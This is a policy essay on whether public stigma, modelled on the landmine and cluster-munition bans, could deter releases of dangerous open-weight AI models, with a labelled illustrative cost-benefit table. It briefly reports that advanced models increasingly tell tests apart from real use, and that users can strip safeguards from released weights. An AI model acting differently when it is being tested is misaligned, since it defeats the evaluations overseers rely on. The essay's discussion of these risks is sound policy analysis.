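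After an attack, investigators might not be able to tell which model the attackers used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), staff of the safety consultancy Concordia AI and of Z.ai, explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers cannot see how people use downloaded weights or trace misuse back to a source. Developers can build identifying marks into a model or its output, but users who control the weights can often remove them. Police might still find the model on a suspect's computer.

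Even if they do, the developer can reply that the attacker would otherwise have used a different model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds to what was already possible. If five similar models are public, each developer can truthfully say that its own made little difference. An army that lays a mine has no such excuse, because that mine injures somebody whom no other mine would have injured. Small marginal risks can also add up to a large one, as the report warns, but this gives critics no particular developer to blame.

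One clear disaster could change this quickly. The cluster munitions convention came less than two years after the bombing of Lebanon. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper warn that a serious incident would bring a public backlash in both countries, and urge governments to act before open models have their "Chernobyl Moment". Unlike the cluster munitions in Lebanon, which deminers could clear afterwards, a model that caused such an incident would remain in circulation.

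### A threshold in place of a class of weapon

The main advocates of limits object only to releasing dangerously capable models, so the limits they want require a capability threshold. The Ottawa Treaty has no such threshold because it bans every anti-personnel mine. The cluster convention is a closer precedent because it exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions and meet several other conditions.

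But an inspector can count and weigh submunitions. The negotiators refused to exempt weapons below a set failure rate, which would have had to be measured in tests, and the M85 had shown how badly test results could mislead. A limit on an AI model's capabilities would also depend on test results.

AI tests can mislead in the same direction. Tse and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testers also have to estimate what a skilled team could get the model to do with further training, which may be much more than it can do at release. The framework therefore recommends a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones. It would also adjust the threshold to a society's ability to withstand the harm, for example through good cyber defences or checks on synthetic DNA orders. The same model could then be unacceptable one year and acceptable the next.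 A shifting threshold is reasonable risk management, but campaigners would struggle to build public disapproval around it.

Developers' own thresholds are also an unstable reference. DeepSeek's tiers change whenever a competitor publishes something stronger. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the policy containing them was gone from the company's website by 4 December, a day after it appeared, and that its contents were known from copies users had saved. DeepSeek may only be revising the policy.

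Campaigners could demand something simpler, that no developer publish the weights of a leading model before independent testers have examined it with its safeguards removed. A reporter can find out whether that happened without settling how dangerous the model is. This rule is the most direct application of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. The proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Oslo Process put it on governments that wanted exemptions.

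Open weights are easier to check than mines. Researchers anywhere can download a published model and test it, so, as Loke and Casper point out, rival countries do not have to trust each other's reports. Nobody can check a guarded mine depot that way. But by the time outsiders can test a model this way, attackers can download it too.

### What a developer could do instead

American forces gave up long-lasting mines because they had a substitute, but they dropped their own limit on unexploded submunitions when they had no replacement for the weapons that exceeded it. A developer that withholds its weights has a substitute, because it can still sell access to the model on its own servers. It can then block abusive users and correct faults, and it may earn more than it would by releasing the weights.

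Hosted access is a poorer substitute for the users. Some cannot let their data leave the building or lack a reliable connection. Others want to retrain a model for a language that large companies neglect, or study its internal workings. Hosted access also makes users dependent on the supplier and its government, because a hosted model, unlike one running on the user's own machines, can be switched off remotely. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

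Tse and colleagues list some options between hosting and publication: staged release, access for vetted researchers, and downloads restricted to approved users. Restricted downloads keep more of the benefits of publication than hosting does, but a single approved user can leak the file.

A developer could also publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. The framework cites studies in which researchers filtered hazardous content out of the training data. The resulting models resisted malicious retraining far better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still supply the missing information when running the model. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model uses the same skills to find software flaws as to program well. Still, Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have both said they will reduce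 their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If that works, the models will keep most of their value and give critics less to object to, much like the American rocket warhead that replaced submunitions with tungsten fragments.

### A weapon with satisfied users

Developers of open weights often depend on foreign goodwill, as Saudi Arabia depended on Britain's. But in the weapons cases, the people whose goodwill mattered, such as farmers and Dutch banks, had no use for the weapons. Programmers, universities and security teams want open weights, and hundreds of companies publicly defended them in 2026. A developer that publishes a powerful model will therefore gain approval from some people as well as lose it from others.

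They may be reacting to the same feature, a model's lack of refusals. The safety organisation SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI saw a gap in safety, but when Hugging Face investigated the attack on its own systems, it had needed a model that would not refuse.

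### When an outsider would release

A simple rule connects these conditions. A developer outside any agreement will publish if

*G* > *p* × *C*

where *G* is what it gains from publishing compared with its best alternative, *p* is the chance that others will blame it, and *C* is the cost they can then impose. Good substitutes reduce *G*. Visible victims and a clear definition raise *p*, and dependence on others raises *C*.

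*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of release decisions, describes a laboratory's private interest in much the same way. The laboratory maximises its profit minus χ times the harm from its decision, where χ is the share of the harm it bears itself. If other people bear nearly all of the harm, χ is close to zero and the laboratory has little reason to hold back. Stigma could raise χ, as could legal liability.

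The following figures are invented to show how the rule works. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Outsider | Gain (*G*) | Chance of blame (*p*) | Cost if blamed (*C*) | Expected cost (*p* × *C*) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed company | 40 | 60% | 200 | 120 | Withholds |
| Chinese start-up with foreign customers | 60 | 50% | 100 | 50 | Releases |
| Anonymous uploader | 0.01 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | Releases |

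The listed company has other businesses to protect, so its expected cost from releasing the weights is far higher than its gain, and it holds back. It would release them if several similar models were already public and the chance of blame fell to 15 percent, because its expected cost would then be $30 million, less than its gain of $40 million.

The start-up gains more from publishing because free weights attract its users, but that gain only narrowly exceeds the expected cost. Critics could change its decision by raising the cost of blame to $150 million, which would make the expected cost $75 million. The decision would also change, without any more disapproval, if hosted access became profitable enough to reduce the gain from publishing to $40 million.

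The uploader might be someone with stolen weights, or someone who has stripped the safeguards from a published model. This person gains only some satisfaction, valued here at $10,000, but has almost no chance of being caught. The uploader also stays anonymous, so there is no named person to stigmatize.

The rule also shows when stigma stops working as a deterrent. A start-up worth $100 million cannot lose more than that, however much damage its model does. If it would go bankrupt without releasing the weights, it stands to gain the same $100 million by releasing them, so only certain ruin would deter it. Myanmar's generals were in a similar position once they were fighting for survival.

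### Who could impose the cost

A legal definition and a published list of companies helped investors drop arms makers, but neither exists for AI weights. Investors also had little to lose by selling their shares in Textron or Hanwha, whereas an AI developer's investors may profit if a free model brings the developer more users. Investor pressure would probably work best on large publicly traded companies.

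Hosting companies are better placed than investors to act before a release spreads. China blocks Hugging Face, but Loke and Casper report that 41 percent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. Those companies therefore rely on an American platform to reach foreign users. But a host has to refuse a model before the first upload. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. According to Transformer, the model was eventually pulled but kept circulating. A refused developer could also publish the files on its own site.

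Cloud companies would have a second chance to act, because the largest models need a lot of hardware. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so most people who want to use it will have to rent chips or pay someone who has rented them. If the big cloud companies refused to run a model, casual misuse would become harder, though a state or a rich criminal group could still buy its own chips.

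Customers are less likely to punish a developer for releasing weights, because they often benefit from the release. Hanwha felt pressure because its other businesses had customers and lenders with no stake in cluster munitions. By that logic, Alibaba, which sells many things besides AI, is more vulnerable to this pressure than a company that makes only models.

The weapons cases provide little evidence about employees, and the one example is discouraging, because Hanwha's munitions staff helped buy the cluster munitions business and kept it going. AI researchers may have more influence, because few people can do their work and competitors want to hire them. More than a thousand employees of leading laboratories signed the July appeal on the pace of automated research, which shows that they will organise, but they have not done so against a release of weights.

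Governments can impose the heaviest penalties. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was weighing trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. But a penalty that applies to every Chinese model cannot discourage the release of a dangerous one, because the developer would face it whether or not it published that model. A penalty can affect the decision only if the government is willing to lift it when the developer behaves well.

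Beijing has more direct power over Chinese developers. In 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China urged developers that publish models to improve their assessments of security flaws, according to The Wire China. Loke and Casper recommend that the two governments start with a technical working group and, if it goes well, then develop shared standards. They recognise that each side will be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

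### Why a single release matters so much

A mine ban saves people even if only some armies comply, because each army that stops laying mines reduces the danger whatever the others do. If ten armies each laid the same number of mines and nine stopped, the danger would fall by about nine tenths.

Suppose instead that ten developers each have a dangerous model, and that each is 90 percent likely to withhold it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. That leaves a 65 percent chance that at least one model becomes public, and anyone can then copy it. Even if each developer were 99 percent likely to withhold its model, the chance of a release would be nearly 10 percent, and the developers would face the same choice again with their next models.

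Users do not need much skill either. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, after which ordinary people only have to download it.

A release also weakens the case for restraint among other developers. Once one dangerous model is public, releasing a second of similar capability adds much less risk, and its developer can use that to justify the release. Mines are different, because mines laid by Norway would be just as harmful whether or not Russia lays them in Ukraine. So a norm against releasing models of a given capability may not survive its first violation, even though a norm against mines can survive many.

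The arithmetic overstates the problem in one respect. The danger depends on the most capable model whose weights are public, and only a few companies can train one near the frontier. If those companies withhold their weights, a weaker developer's release does less damage. Delay also helps, because software companies could use an extra six months to fix flaws that a new model would expose, though it would help less against a new biological virus.

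### Why stigma might work

Only a few companies matter, and they are publicly known, with offices and foreign customers. A developer that wants users has to announce its release, so it cannot deny responsibility the way armies deny laying mines. The developer's alternative to releasing the weights may also be profitable. Stigma would not have to last for decades to be useful, because even delaying a release gives defenders time.

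Some developers have also begun to use language that critics could cite against them. Adam Bower argued that governments outside the Ottawa Treaty accepted its humanitarian aims, claimed an exception for themselves, and then found their own conduct harder to defend. The framework that Z.ai's staff helped write recommends suspending release whenever a model crosses its red lines. It takes those red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, and Guancha reports that DeepSeek's policy also refers to the Concordia framework. A Chinese company that released a model that crossed these red lines would have to explain why it had ignored a Chinese standard, which it could not dismiss as an American attempt to hold it back.

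Loke and Casper argue that a disaster would damage the whole open ecosystem. Developers and platforms that want to keep sharing models therefore have a further reason to shun a reckless release, and their criticism would be more credible than Anthropic's. The mine campaign drew on surgeons and deminers who had nothing to sell, whereas some of the best-known critics of open weights sell closed models.

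### Why it might fail

In South Korea and Israel, pressure on reputable companies moved the production of cluster munitions to companies with less to lose. Campaigners could still count these cases as partial successes because fewer producers were willing to make the weapon. But one willing publisher is enough to make dangerous weights public, so if the listed company in the example withheld its model and the start-up released an equally strong one, the public would be no safer.

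The weapons record also suggests that states outside the treaties give up weapons they can spare and return to them when they feel threatened. Chinese policymakers value open weights partly because they soften the effect of American restrictions on chip exports, according to The Wire China. If those restrictions tighten, open releases will become more useful to the policymakers, and Chinese developers will gain less at home by listening to foreign critics.

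The other difficulty is timing, because disapproval of mines and cluster munitions grew after people had seen what they did. Disapproval of releasing dangerous weights would have to be strong enough before the first disaster, when its opponents can point to real benefits and few proven harms. Stigma therefore has a fair chance of persuading established companies to delay or weaken some releases, but a much poorer chance of permanently keeping a given capability from the public.

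### Releases that stigma could suppress

If disapproval became strong, it could stop releases that would have made people safer. A university or small company might not publish a harmless model if it feared the public would not distinguish that model from a dangerous one.

In Commey's model, withholding a powerful AI model can also backfire. Skilled attackers may steal it, copy its abilities or find a foreign equivalent, while small security teams wait. In the illustrative baseline, these attackers obtain a substitute after about 13 months on average and defenders after about 17. By the end of the first year, 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have one. An immediate release would give access to the remaining 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders, so defenders would gain more if the model is equally useful to both.

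The result does not settle the argument for release. Amateur attackers, who could not have found a substitute, would gain almost the full capability. Nobody has measured the waiting times, and one successful attack may do more harm than many defenders can prevent. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each of four policies came out best in some of them: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

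Commey also shows that a company acting in its own interest may release a model too freely when others are harmed by misuse, or keep it closed too long because it profits from selling access. Stigma would correct the first error but worsen the second, because it would give a company that wanted to protect its sales a respectable reason to keep its model closed.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but would require their developers to reduce the risks to acceptable levels, like any other AI company. A norm against publishing leading models without testing them first would fit that position and would threaten few useful releases.

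But it might not stop many dangerous releases. Z.ai let security partners try GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, and Anthropic still concluded that the release had strengthened malicious hackers. The mine campaigners avoided this problem by refusing every exception, which kept their demand simple enough to use in shaming governments. They could do this because mines were useful only to the armies that laid them.
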